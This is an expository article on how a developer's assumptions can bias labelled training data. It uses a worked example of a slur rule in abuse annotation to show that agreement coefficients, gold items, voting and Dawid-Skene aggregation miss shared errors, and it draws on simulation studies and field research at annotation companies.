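# Annotator training and quality checks as safeguards against developer bias in labelled data

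## How data are labelled and where a developer's assumptions can enter

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching categories, scores or other marks to examples used to train or test a machine-learning model. The examples may be photographs, medical scans, sentences or a chatbot's answers. The people who assign the labels are called annotators. Some are crowdworkers who take small paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, while others are contractors, students or specialists such as radiologists. The developer, meaning the company, client or research team that commissions the labels, usually decides what they mean.

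A developer's assumptions can end up in the data even if no annotator shares them, and are then hard to detect. Developers usually train a model on one part of a labelled dataset and test it on the rest. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, a dissertation on bias in annotation, Beck (2025) points out that performance metrics cannot detect an error that occurs in both parts.

Suppose a company that runs a video site wants a model that hides abusive comments. It hires annotators to mark several thousand comments as abusive or not abusive. These steps are typical. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) summarises the recommended practice, in which a developer runs a small pilot study, then has the data labelled in batches, with a check after each. If a check reveals problems, the developer may give the annotators more training,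 improve the guideline or have the data labelled again.

### From the construct to the guideline

The company starts with a construct, which is what the labels should capture. "Abuse", for example, covers at least two things, a property of the comment and an effect on the person who reads it. *Subjective Isms?* (2024), a paper on the annotation of online abuse, argues for separating the offence a comment causes from the abuse itself. If the company asks annotators to mark whatever would offend a reader, it has assumed that offensive comments and abusive comments are the same.

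A developer also has to choose which comments to label. Abuse is rare, so a random sample would contain little of it, and many developers screen the material first. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, screened comments for a dataset of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments, which annotators marked as sexist or not. They gave a language model a short definition of sexism and ran it on 77,603 comments. The model flagged 16.8 per cent of them, and flagged comments made up 41.9 per cent of the sample. Bazaid and Zubiaga deliberately kept many unflagged comments as well, because otherwise the dataset might have held only what the model already recognised. A company that leaves out unflagged comments assumes that its filter identifies abuse as the company defines it.

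By using only two label categories, the company assumes that a mild insult and a death threat belong together and that every comment clearly fits one category or the other. Other developers have chosen very different labels. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) compares existing abuse datasets, including one with four yes-or-no labels and another with 53 such labels plus 11 numerical scores.

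The guideline gives annotators written instructions, with definitions and examples. The company could borrow from the guideline in *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), which covers comments in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. It defines abuse as language that "attacks, insults, demeans, or threatens an individual or group", and its examples include threats, profanity directed at others and "derogatory terms". Criticism and disagreement without such language do not count as abuse.

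Suppose the company turns "derogatory terms" into a rule that any comment with a slur is abusive. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, had a similar rule for their dataset of 16,914 tweets. The first of their eleven criteria for an offensive tweet is that it "uses a sexist or racial slur". Read literally, this criterion leaves little room for harmless tweets that contain clearly offensive words, yet they expected their collection to include some. The assumption behind the rule is that a slur is hostile whoever uses it, but members of the targeted groups also use slurs among themselves as a sign of solidarity. According to Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, automated moderation frequently flags these reclaimed uses as abuse.

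An assumption in the guideline can affect many labels because, as Beck observes, a developer writes the guideline once, many annotators read it, and similar guidelines often serve several tasks. The effect is also hard to trace afterwards because annotators normally do not record which part of the guideline they relied on, a gap that *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) aims to close. If the company later doubts its slur rule, it can search for comments that contain slurs, but it cannot tell which of them annotators marked only because of the slur.

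### From the annotators to the final label

When the company recruits annotators, it makes an assumption about whose reading counts. Artstein's handbook chapter *Inter-annotator Agreement* (2017) advises researchers to draw annotators from a well-defined population, so that they know which assumptions the annotators share. In their pilot, Bazaid and Zubiaga first accepted anyone who lived in the right country. They found that some participants' labels "diverged markedly" from the rest, and then required nationality and birth there too. The stricter requirement is defensible for a dataset about how each community judges sexism, but it builds in a view of who belongs to the community. A less careful developer could tighten the criteria in the same way to remove people who merely disagree.

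Hiring annotators from the groups that slurs target does not settle how to label posts containing slurs either. Chance and colleagues had 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities label 100 posts for each of three slurs aimed at their own community. Agreement was low, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.06 and 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The groups were small, came from AI research networks and received no training, so the results cannot be generalised to these communities as a whole. They are still evidence against assuming that any one member can supply the correct label.

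Next the company trains its annotators by going through the guideline with them and holding calibration sessions, where they compare answers and arrive at a common reading. Klie and colleagues recommend feedback in both directions, since an annotator who disagrees with the trainer may have found an error that the guideline's writers missed, rather than misunderstood it. Training also affects the later checks. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, warns that if annotators share understandings that nobody could pass on to a new team, their agreement will look better than it should.

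To test annotators during the work, the company hides gold items among the ordinary comments, each with an answer fixed in advance, often by experts. This assumes that the answer key is right and that performance on easy items carries over to hard ones. Bazaid and Zubiaga used 450 gold items, on which their annotators scored 98.3 per cent on average. Yet the same annotators split on 34.1 per cent of the comments in the final dataset, and their agreement was only moderate (0.532 on Fleiss' kappa, another chance-corrected coefficient). Bazaid and Zubiaga offer a likely explanation, which is that gold items are clear cases and "do not test the boundary". A wrong answer key would be a worse problem. If the key marks a friendly comment containing a slur as "abusive", an annotator who understood the comment fails the test.

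The company can also order double-labelling, in which two or more annotators label the same comment without seeing each other's answers, or review, in which a second person sees the existing label and accepts or corrects it. If it orders double-labelling, the company assumes that the annotators will not make the same mistake for the same reason. If it orders review, it assumes that the reviewer has an independent view and will act on it.

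Waseem and Hovy labelled tweets for sexism and racism themselves, then had an outside annotator, a student of gender studies, review the labels to mitigate bias. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84, but 98 per cent of her changes turned a label into "neither sexist nor racist". Careless mistakes would be unlikely to run so strongly in one direction. Waseem and Hovy explain that when a tweet lacked context, she tended to see no sexism, while they preferred to see it. The review therefore revealed a difference in standards but could not show whose standard was right.

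Adjudication settles the remaining disputes by discussion, by vote or by a senior person's decision. Voting relies on the majority being right, but Klie and colleagues note that it can override valid minority views. If the company's head of policy decides every dispute instead, her reading becomes the label without anyone checking it.

### Error, bias, reliability and validity

Suppose the company wants to hide hostile comments and leave friendly ones alone. A tired annotator who clicks "abusive" on a cooking tip has made a random error, which follows no pattern and which a colleague is unlikely to repeat. An annotator who marks all criticism of his own religion as abusive shows annotator bias, a systematic gap between the labels and the construct that comes from his beliefs. The slur rule causes developer bias, a systematic gap that comes from a choice by the developer. Because all annotators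 follow the rule, they make a shared error, all in the same direction.

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, use the related term "design biases" for biases that come from a developer's assumptions. They list decisions through which these biases enter, such as the choice of data source, language and annotators. In one test, volunteers from around the world relabelled 300 items from the hate-speech dataset DynaHate. The published labels correlated more strongly with the judgements of native English speakers (0.70) than with those of other volunteers (0.46). But Santy and colleagues also found that datasets align closely with their original annotators, and the correlations alone cannot separate the developer's influence from the annotators'.

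Reliability is the extent to which repeated labelling gives the same result, and validity is the extent to which labels capture the construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, associates random error with poor reliability and systematic error with poor validity. Perfectly reliable labels can still be invalid. If 60 of the company's comments contain a slur and 25 of these are friendly, two annotators who follow the slur rule exactly will mark all 60 as abusive. They will agree on every one of these comments, but 25 of the labels will be wrong by the company's own construct. Artstein and Poesio (2008) note in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two observers may "share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong".

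How to fix labelling problems depends on whether they come from poor reliability or poor validity. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains, for tests of bias in language models, that a measure with poor reliability may be well conceived but poorly carried out, while one with poor validity may be measuring something else altogether. More practice could help the tired annotator, but it would only make the slur rule's results more uniform.

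Developers nevertheless check reliability far more readily, because the annotators are producing the labels for the first time and there is usually no correct set to compare them with. Artstein describes the standard reasoning, in which the labelling scheme, "as envisioned by the experimenter", defines what counts as correct, and researchers test whether annotators apply it consistently. A check based on this reasoning does not test the developer's own idea of what is correct.

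### When the developer's standard belongs in the labels

It can be appropriate for a developer to build its own views into the labels. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply one standard set by the developer, whatever they think themselves. This suits an engineer whose model must enforce a platform's content policy. In descriptive labelling, the developer collects the annotators' own differing judgements, which suits a researcher studying how people differ over hate speech. Disagreement between annotators is a sign of a misapplied or inadequate guideline in the engineer's case, but may be the finding in the researcher's.

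An experiment in the same paper shows how much detailed guidelines can increase agreement between annotators. Röttger and colleagues divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave them all the same 200 tweets, each of which had split earlier annotators two to one. The first group was asked whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.20. The second group was asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and received only a short definition; their kappa was 0.15. The third group got the same question as the second with detailed guidelines, and reached 0.78. Evidently the detail produced the agreement, and merely asking annotators to be objective did little. The experiment did not test whether the criteria were good, and worse criteria in equal detail might have produced a similar figure.

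The video company's project is prescriptive, so the labels are supposed to reflect its policy. If the policy bans slurs from everyone, then labels that follow the slur rule are what the company asked for, and a critic who objects to them is objecting to the policy. The rule becomes developer bias if the company meant to hide only hostility but also hides affectionate uses of slurs. It also becomes bias if the company releases the labels as a dataset of "abuse" in general, because others may then train models on one company's rule without knowing it. A descriptive project should include much less of the developer's view, since leading examples or the dismissal of annotators who disagree would distort the judgements the developer set out to collect.

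Datasets often leave their aim unclear. Röttger and colleagues placed eleven abuse datasets on a scale from descriptive to prescriptive and found two that fitted neither end. One was Waseem and Hovy's, because criteria such as a "problematic" hashtag leave the decision to the annotator. Such labels neither survey opinion nor apply a rule consistently, so it is hard to say what standard to measure bias against. A clear prescriptive guideline at least puts the standard in writing. Röttger and colleagues argue that other people can then review and challenge it, though they can do so only if the developer lets them see it.

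Most of the usual precautions address bias from annotators rather than from the developer. In *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, a guidance document from French transport and aerospace engineers, Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) make six recommendations against annotation bias. Five concern the annotators and their output, such as assessing their ability, giving them items in random order and recording who assigned each label. The sixth is that experts should define and validate the instructions. But Beck adds that the less leeway annotators have, the more the dataset depends on whoever commissioned it.

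Developers use training and quality checks to make annotators follow the guideline. If the guideline or the choice of construct behind it is flawed, an annotator or reviewer might notice and object, which would keep the flaw out of the labels. But the checks might also miss the flaw, or spread it to more labels by correcting annotators who would have labelled a comment differently.

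## What double-labelling can and cannot detect: theory and simulation

Double-labelling measures how well two annotators agree. Some kinds of error affect this measure and others don't. Arithmetic on made-up examples is enough to find out which, because we know the correct label for every comment in them, unlike a developer working with new data.

### How agreement coefficients work

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two annotators agree, but it overstates their reliability when one label is much more common than the other. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, 95 per cent of the items belong to one category. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5 per cent of the items, so an observed agreement of 90 per cent would be worse than chance.

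Cohen's kappa corrects for this. For two annotators, the formula is:

kappa = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Ao is the observed agreement, the share of items that both annotators labelled the same way. Ae is the expected agreement, the share that would match if each annotator assigned labels at random in their own overall proportions. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance (Ao − Ae) divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance (1 − Ae). It is negative if the annotators agree less often than chance would predict.

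Krippendorff's alpha is instead calculated from disagreement, as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle any number of annotators and missing labels, and it can count small disagreements less than large ones. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger's chances, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when it took the order of the scale into account and 0.48 when every mismatch counted the same, because most of the disagreements were a single step apart.

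The two coefficients also define chance differently. Alpha pools everyone's labels and so treats the annotators as interchangeable, whereas kappa takes into account how often each annotator uses each label. Hayes and Krippendorff object that systematic disagreement can then inflate kappa. If one annotator marks far more comments as abusive than the other, expected agreement falls, and the same observed agreement produces a higher kappa. Artstein and Poesio recommend alpha or a similar coefficient for testing reliability, but they see some merit in kappa's approach. If a habitually optimistic stock analyst and a habitually pessimistic one both recommend buying a share, their agreement deserves more trust than that of two optimists. In practice the two coefficients usually give similar values.

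Neither coefficient measures validity, because both formulas compare annotators only with one another.

### Which errors lower agreement

In *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning*, Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier (2023) distinguish between random errors, systematic errors of individual annotators and systematic errors that annotators share. Random errors lower agreement because two annotators seldom make them on the same item. If two annotators each independently mislabel 5 per cent of comments, they will both mislabel only one comment in 400, so almost every error produces a disagreement.

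An annotator's own bias also lowers agreement, unless the second annotator shares it. Oschatz and colleagues give the example of annotators who read messages from politicians they support more favourably than messages from opponents. Two annotators with opposite loyalties will disagree about these messages, but two supporters of the same party may share the error and agree.

A shared error moves both labels in the same direction, so they still match. Besides common beliefs, Oschatz and colleagues list unclear definitions and insufficient training as causes. Annotators can also drift together if they talk to each other or if familiarity with the material makes them all more or less sensitive to it. Artstein and Poesio advise using more than two annotators, partly to make it less likely that they all share "a deviant reading of the annotation guidelines". This helps when annotators misread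 the guideline, but if the guideline itself is wrong, everyone who follows it correctly will repeat the mistake.

The developer could instead ask the same annotator to label an item again later. *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues for measuring this kind of consistency, which researchers rarely report. The check can catch a momentary slip, because the annotator will probably not repeat it, but a stable prejudice or a rule in the guideline will produce the same label both times.

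### A worked example

Suppose the video company with the slur rule collects 1,000 comments, of which 200 are abusive. Another 100 are harmless but contain a slur, and the guideline counts these as abusive too. The remaining 700 are harmless, and the guideline counts them as harmless. Two annotators try to follow the guideline, but each departs from it at random on 5 per cent of the comments. An adjudicator settles their disagreements by following the guideline exactly.

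Both annotators follow the guideline on 90.25 per cent of the comments (0.95 × 0.95) and both depart from it on 0.25 per cent (0.05 × 0.05). Because there are only two labels, they also give the same label when both depart from the guideline, so observed agreement is 0.905. Each annotator marks as abusive 285 of the 300 comments that the guideline counts as abusive and 35 of the other 700, for a total of 320. Expected agreement is therefore 0.32² + 0.68², or 0.565, and kappa is (0.905 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565), or about 0.78.

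That is a respectable result. Artstein and Poesio report that values from 0.6 to 0.8 count as "substantial" agreement on a scale popular in medicine, while computational linguists usually aim for 0.8 and accept tentative conclusions above 0.67.

The table compares the labels with the construct, which is hostility.

| Comments | Number | Wrong labels from one annotator | Wrong labels after adjudication |
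|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 200 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, no slur | 700 | 35 | 1.75 |
| Harmless, with a slur | 100 | 95 | 99.75 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 102 |

Double-labelling and adjudication cut the error rate measured against the guideline from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, but they cut the error rate measured against the construct only from 14 per cent to 10.2 per cent. The whole improvement comes from the 900 comments on which the guideline is right. Among the 100 comments on which it is wrong, the number of wrong labels rises from 95 to nearly 100, because the only correct labels there came from annotators who by mistake departed from the guideline. The two annotators disagree about nine or ten of these comments, and each time the adjudicator overrules the one who was right.

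Kappa does not detect the problem. If the company dropped the slur rule and the annotators kept slipping at the same rate, kappa would fall to 0.73, because "abusive" is a rarer label under the better guideline, which raises the agreement expected by chance. A company that chose between the two guidelines by kappa alone would therefore choose the worse one. More training would not help either. If it halved the slips to 2.5 per cent with the slur rule in place, kappa would rise to 0.89, but each annotator would mislabel 97.5 of the 100 affected comments instead of 95.

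These results assume that both annotators accept the slur rule. Suppose instead that one ignores it and judges every comment by its hostility, with the usual 5 per cent of slips. Kappa then drops to 0.56. The two annotators disagree about 90 or 91 of the 100 affected comments, but only about 85 or 86 of the other 900. Double-labelling detects the problem because one annotator no longer makes the shared error. But an adjudicator who follows the guideline will remove the evidence by overruling the dissenting annotator. Of the 95 affected comments this annotator labelled correctly, only about five will keep a correct label. The company may also conclude from the low kappa that this annotator needs retraining.

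### Simulated annotators and a test set with the same error

Oschatz and colleagues studied these errors in a computer simulation. They generated documents with known correct labels, 20 per cent of them positive, and gave each document three features related to its label. Five simulated annotators then labelled the documents. In the first version, the annotators made only random errors. In the second, each annotator also gave some features too much or too little weight, independently of the others. In the third, these errors in weighting were correlated across annotators. The slur rule would be an error of this third kind, because every annotator would give too much weight to the same feature. They ran each version 1,000 times at each of 21 levels of error, for a total of 63,000 runs.

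Oschatz and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of items marked positive that are positive) with recall (the share of positive items that were found). Shared errors lowered the true F1 score at every level of alpha, so good agreement did not rule them out. Individual biases did less harm than random errors at the same level of alpha because they were unrelated and tended to cancel out across the five annotators. The biases of real annotators from similar backgrounds may not cancel out as well, and Oschatz and colleagues still advise avoiding both shared and individual systematic errors "at all costs".

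They also tested three ways of turning several annotators' work into a dataset: giving each document to a single annotator, taking the majority's label, and keeping only the documents on which everyone agreed. For each method, they trained a simple statistical model on part of the labelled data and tested it on another part, as developers do. They compared the observed F1 score from this test with the true score, which they could calculate because they knew the correct labels.

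With single annotators or majority labels, the observed score was slightly too low. Keeping only unanimous documents, seemingly the strictest of the three standards, distorted the score most, making it too high. When alpha was 0.4 and the errors were shared, the observed score exceeded the true one by 0.15 to 0.2 on average, and by as much as 0.5 in some runs. Oschatz and colleagues suggest that this selection leaves only easy documents, so the model is neither trained nor tested on hard ones. The simulation used five annotators and one very simple model, but a repeat with three annotators gave similar results.

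Oschatz and colleagues found that the gap between the observed and true scores closed as agreement improved, but with some faulty guidelines the gap remains even when agreement is perfect. Suppose the video company's annotators make no slips, so kappa is 1, and a model learns to reproduce their labels perfectly. It marks 300 comments as abusive, all 300 match the test labels, and the observed F1 score is 1. Only 200 of these comments are abusive, so the true precision is two-thirds and the true F1 score is 0.8. As Beck warned, the test cannot reveal an error that is in both the training labels and the test labels.

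Earlier simulations by Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, pointed the same way. They found that machine learning tolerates unreliable labels as long as the disagreements look like random noise. If the disagreements follow a pattern, a model can learn it along with the real patterns in the data, and its test results then look better than they should. Artstein and Poesio accept that agreement therefore predicts a model's success poorly, but answer that researchers measure it to find out whether the labels capture something real, for which agreement is only a minimum requirement. They write that deciding whether a guideline is appropriate is "ultimately a qualitative" decision.

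### Why votes, gold items and skill estimates miss the same error

Majority voting is the simplest way for developers to improve on two annotators and an adjudicator. If three annotators who all follow the slur rule vote on each comment, the majority departs from the guideline on 0.7 per cent of comments, and about 99 of the 100 affected comments get the wrong label. With five annotators the figure rises to 99.9, because adding voters makes the result match the guideline more closely.

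Gold items written by the developer can do more damage because they also affect who stays on the project. Suppose the company prepares 50 gold items in the same proportions as its comments. Five of them are friendly comments with slurs, which the answer key marks as abusive. An annotator who follows the guideline with the usual slips will score 95 per cent on average. One who correctly judges all 50 by their hostility will score 90 per cent. With a pass mark of 92 per cent, the company will usually keep the first annotator and always reject the second.

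A more sophisticated method estimates each annotator's skill and gives better annotators more weight. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patients' records, where several observers may disagree and nobody knows the true answer. A modern software version repeats two steps, according to its manual page, Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*. It first estimates each item's probable true label from the annotators' responses, the overall frequency of each label and a table of each annotator's errors. It then uses these probable labels to re-estimate the error tables.

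This improves on voting because the program can detect that one annotator is careless and another is too quick to see abuse, and adjust for both. But its only evidence is the annotators' responses, so the label it reports as true is the one that best explains those responses.

Suppose three annotators label the company's 1,000 comments. Two follow the slur rule, one ignores it, and all three make accidental errors 5 per cent of the time. Their labels fit the method's assumptions perfectly if the guideline's answers are treated as true. By that standard, the annotator who ignores the rule misses 105 of 300 abusive comments, so the program gives him an error rate of 35 per cent for abuse, even though 95 of those 105 labels are correct. If all three had followed the rule, the program would have rated each of them 95 per cent accurate and reported nothing unusual.

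Newer statistical models divide errors into more kinds. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate errors due to the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator and passing lapses such as those caused by tiredness. A developer could use this to decide whether to clarify the items or retrain the annotators. However, the analysis needs some standard of truth, and one of their models uses the annotators' consensus, so an error that all annotators share counts as correct.

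### Designs that could expose a shared error

To detect a shared error, a developer needs labels from people who do not share it, but only for part of the dataset. Artstein and Poesio describe the usual practice, in which one annotator labels most items and the developer measures agreement on a small subset. That subset has to include enough difficult cases. A random sample of 100 comments would contain only about ten of the friendly comments with slurs.

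One option is to bring in new annotators who have only the written guideline. For a proper test of agreement, Krippendorff requires annotators to work independently, without discussing the task, and to receive identical written instructions "and only these". In his view, their qualifications should also be common enough that others could replace them. Similarly, *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, a paper on the analysis of texts such as interviews, distinguishes internal reliability, shown by agreement within the team that wrote the instructions, from external reliability, shown by agreement among people who had no part in writing them.

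The requirement conflicts with much of what developers do to improve labels. Artstein and Poesio name several common practices that break it, such as adding rules during annotation, using long-term collaborators who know the purpose of the research, and letting annotators settle hard cases together. A company can keep these practices, train its regular annotators as it likes, and set aside a sample for newcomers to label.

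Newcomers can reveal an error introduced in training, but not one in the written guideline, because they will apply it too. Suppose a trainer introduced the slur rule in a calibration session and it is not in the written guideline. The trained annotators still agree with each other at a kappa of 0.78, but newcomers who judge by hostility agree with them only at 0.56, and just over half of the disagreements concern the 100 affected comments. Even perfect agreement therefore does not establish accuracy, and Krippendorff goes too far when he writes that perfect replicability means the data are "perfect representations of the coded phenomena". Elsewhere in the same text he ranks replicability below accuracy, which requires comparison with a trusted standard, and he admits that such standards are rarely available.

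To test the written rule itself, the company could tell a second team only the purpose, which is to hide hostile comments and leave friendly ones alone, and have that team write its own guideline with its own definitions and examples. Separate groups of annotators would then label the same sample, one group under each guideline. If the second team did not think of a slur rule, the two sets of labels would differ mainly on friendly comments that contain slurs. Someone would then have to read the disputed comments with the purpose in mind, because the comparison would not show which guideline was right. The test would fail if both teams started from the same assumption, which is more likely if they work for the same company.

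Gold items labelled by outsiders would test the guideline more directly. The outsiders should understand the construct but should not have read the guideline, or they may repeat its answers. If they labelled 100 randomly chosen comments, an annotator who followed the guideline would get about 14 wrong by their labels. Nine or ten of those 14 would be friendly comments with slurs, but the total alone could look like carelessness. The company therefore has to examine the failures by type and accept that they may be evidence against its guideline.

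The choice of outsiders also matters. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of annotation research, cites a study of simplified texts for people with intellectual disabilities. Academic and clinical experts often overestimated what these readers could understand, so the experts' answers were a poor standard for judging the texts. Members of the affected group may be better judges but, as Chance and colleagues found, they will not always agree. Several outsiders should therefore judge each item, and the company should not force a single answer when they disagree.

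The easiest measure is to keep every annotator's label instead of only the final one. In the example with one dissenting annotator, the individual labels show disagreement on 90.5 per cent of the friendly comments with slurs and on 9.5 per cent of the rest, a difference that the adjudicated labels do not show. Artstein warns that an overall agreement coefficient can hide such differences, and recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data as well as to accept or reject a labelling scheme. Chew and colleagues suggest that developers also collect repeated judgements and record information about the annotators.

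Keeping the labels helps only if an annotator dissents. When both annotators accept the slur rule, they disagree on 9.5 per cent of the affected comments and 9.5 per cent of the rest, so even a complete record of their labels does not reveal the problem. Annotators may also have doubts that they do not express in their labels. Munir and colleagues describe annotators who suppress their own view and guess what the client wants because they fear they will not be paid.

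### Is disagreement error or information?

Researchers disagree about how to treat disagreement between annotators. The traditional view treats it as a fault to remove. Artstein and Poesio write that if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data. Krippendorff adds that unreliable data leave researchers unsure what they are analysing and make it hard for others to build on the results. Oschatz and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.8 before training a model. This view is strongest for prescriptive labelling, where all annotators are supposed to apply the same standard.

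Munir and colleagues take the opposite view. They reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and concluded that the field too often treats disagreement as noise when it reflects real differences in experience. In their view, majority voting silences minorities, and statistical models that treat annotators as "noisy sensors" count a different perspective as an error. They cite a study in which developers could choose the make-up of a simulated jury, and changing it altered 14 per cent of toxicity decisions. The dissenting annotator to whom the Dawid and Skene method assigns a 35 per cent error rate illustrates their complaint.

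The experiment by Röttger and colleagues showed that detailed guidelines can be enough to produce high agreement. The claim that high kappa or alpha scores require developers to eliminate divergent annotators or labels is therefore too strong.

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, takes a position between the two. He still regards agreement as fundamental to reliable data, but warns that it can result from "oversimplified or biased guidelines" and that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity. He recommends publishing agreement figures with evidence of validity, such as ambiguous examples or comparisons with an external reference. For subjective tasks, he suggests that preserving the disagreement may be better than imposing one answer.

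Chew and colleagues tried to settle the question for one dataset. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs and explained their answers. Two months later they reviewed all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. When Chew and colleagues counted an answer as wrong only if its own author later rejected it, errors depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. They concluded that the disagreements mostly reflected stable differences in interpretation.

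Their evidence is more mixed than this conclusion suggests. They had proposed that if annotators have different but consistent interpretations, the variance between people who gave the answers, and between pairs of annotators, should be much larger than the variance between items. In the review stage, the variance was 0.02 for those who gave the answers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was in how strictly annotators judged answers. With only four annotators, it is also hard to separate a general difference in interpretation from the habits of one or two people.

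Chew and colleagues raise a caveat that is more important for a developer looking for its own bias. Two annotators may agree consistently because they see the matter the same way, or because they learned from the same guideline or training examples, and the statistics look the same in both cases. If disagreements clustered around slurs, the video company would know which comments to reread, but it would still have to judge whether those comments were hostile to decide who was right.

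## Field studies of annotation work and of training sessions

In the video company's case, double-labelling exposed the slur rule only when one annotator ignored it. Whether real annotators ignore or question a rule depends partly on how companies organise the work. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied this in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* by observing two companies that label images for clients.

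Miceli and colleagues did several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies in 2019 and conducted 24 interviews. One company, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods. The other, in Sofia, had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, nearly all of them refugees from the Middle East. The researchers interviewed annotators and managers at both companies, managers of larger annotation companies, and staff of a Berlin firm that buys labelled images. They deliberately chose companies with clear hierarchies and workers from vulnerable groups because they expected power to be easier to observe there, so the two companies are not a cross-section of the industry.

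### Three labelling projects

A Spanish client commissioned the Sofia company to label photographs of damaged cars. Annotators picked the damaged part from a list, outlined the damage, and classified its type and severity. The client supplied the software and a document with step-by-step instructions and example pictures. Eva, the company's founder, explained the instructions at a briefing, and an annotator called Ali translated them into Arabic for those who needed it (both names are pseudonyms). Ali reviewed the pictures every day. If he was dissatisfied with the outlines or the annotators' labels were visibly inconsistent, he called them into the office and worked with them for a few hours.

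Eva considered these "alignment meetings", a form of calibration session, essential. In her experience, labelling problems come less from laziness than from people interpreting the same thing differently, and the remedy is "the standardization of everyone's understanding". The meetings could get annotators to grade a scratch the same way, but they were much less suited to testing whether the client's grades made sense, because the annotators did not know what the labels were for. Eva had only a vague idea that the client was developing a tool for insurers, and Ali did not know the purpose and had not asked.

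Annotators on a project in Buenos Aires had more freedom than usual because the client let them choose the categories. The client, a large local corporation, was trying out several annotation companies by having each of them count and classify the vehicles that drove into a petrol station, using camera footage. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst watched an hour of video together. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks. They wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed a separate category.

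The right categories depend on the client's purpose. A client that wants to estimate fuel sales needs different categories from one that wants to plan the width of its lanes. The team did not know what this client expected, so it guessed. Nati, the quality analyst, described this as "thinking, imagining [the client] wants this or that". Even without a guideline, annotators tried to reproduce the developer's assumptions, and they added their own assumptions about what the developer's might be.

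The same project shows how cost can rule out double-labelling. Each annotator counted a single category to save time. Nati asked how the team could check accuracy with one person per category and too few reviewers, but she expected the client to refuse to pay for cross-checks.

In the third project, also in Sofia, annotators worked on photographs of people, like those found on a mobile phone, for a local computer vision company's facial recognition model. Their instructions, sent in a short email, were to draw a box around each face and label the person's sex, age group and ethnicity. The ethnicity options were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". The list had no separate category for people from the Middle East, where almost all the company's annotators came from.

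Miceli and colleagues thought these labels were hard to assign and repeatedly asked the annotators how they did it. Ali was surprised by the question. To show how he recognised someone over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around the person's eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" He thought the project was easier to manage than others because nobody on the team had asked him anything. The other annotators also found the categories straightforward.

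When everyone accepts a category as obvious, nobody asks the questions that might alert the developer to a shared error. The interviews are weaker evidence of what the annotators privately thought. Many of the annotators in Sofia spoke limited English, and Miceli and colleagues report that some oversimplified their answers. The founder had also proposed the interviewees, who may have been reluctant to criticise a client's project.

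The doubts that Miceli and colleagues recorded came from people at the company who did not assign the labels. Eva called the project one of the most "controversial" in her portfolio, but believed that clients would not spend time or money on such questions. Anna, an intern assessing the company's social impact, suspected that clients preferred a contractor that "doesn't ask too many questions". She also found it hard to explain categories such as race and gender to annotators who spoke another language. The company had little to gain from raising these doubts with the client.

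### Deference to the client

At these companies, reviewers may confirm or correct an annotator's labels, team leaders may supervise the reviewers, and quality analysts may measure the results. Some large clients also hire outside consultants or order the same labels from several companies. In principle, any of these people could notice a bad category.

Miceli and colleagues found that annotators at both companies resolved doubts by passing them up the hierarchy toward the client more often than by discussing them with one another or comparing their labels. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, said that if she could not answer an annotator's question, she asked the team leader, who could ask the quality department, which could ask the client. A question that reaches the client may prompt it to correct the guideline. But if the problem is the client's own assumption, the client has to judge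 an assumption it made itself.

Elisabeth recalled being certain of her interpretation on one project until the client rejected it, and she concluded, "I had been wrong all along." She may well have been wrong, but she treated the client's correction as sufficient proof. When Miceli and colleagues asked people at both companies, and managers elsewhere, to define quality, the answers similarly amounted to doing what the client expects. A company that defines quality this way will approve labels that reflect the developer's bias and correct labels that depart from it.

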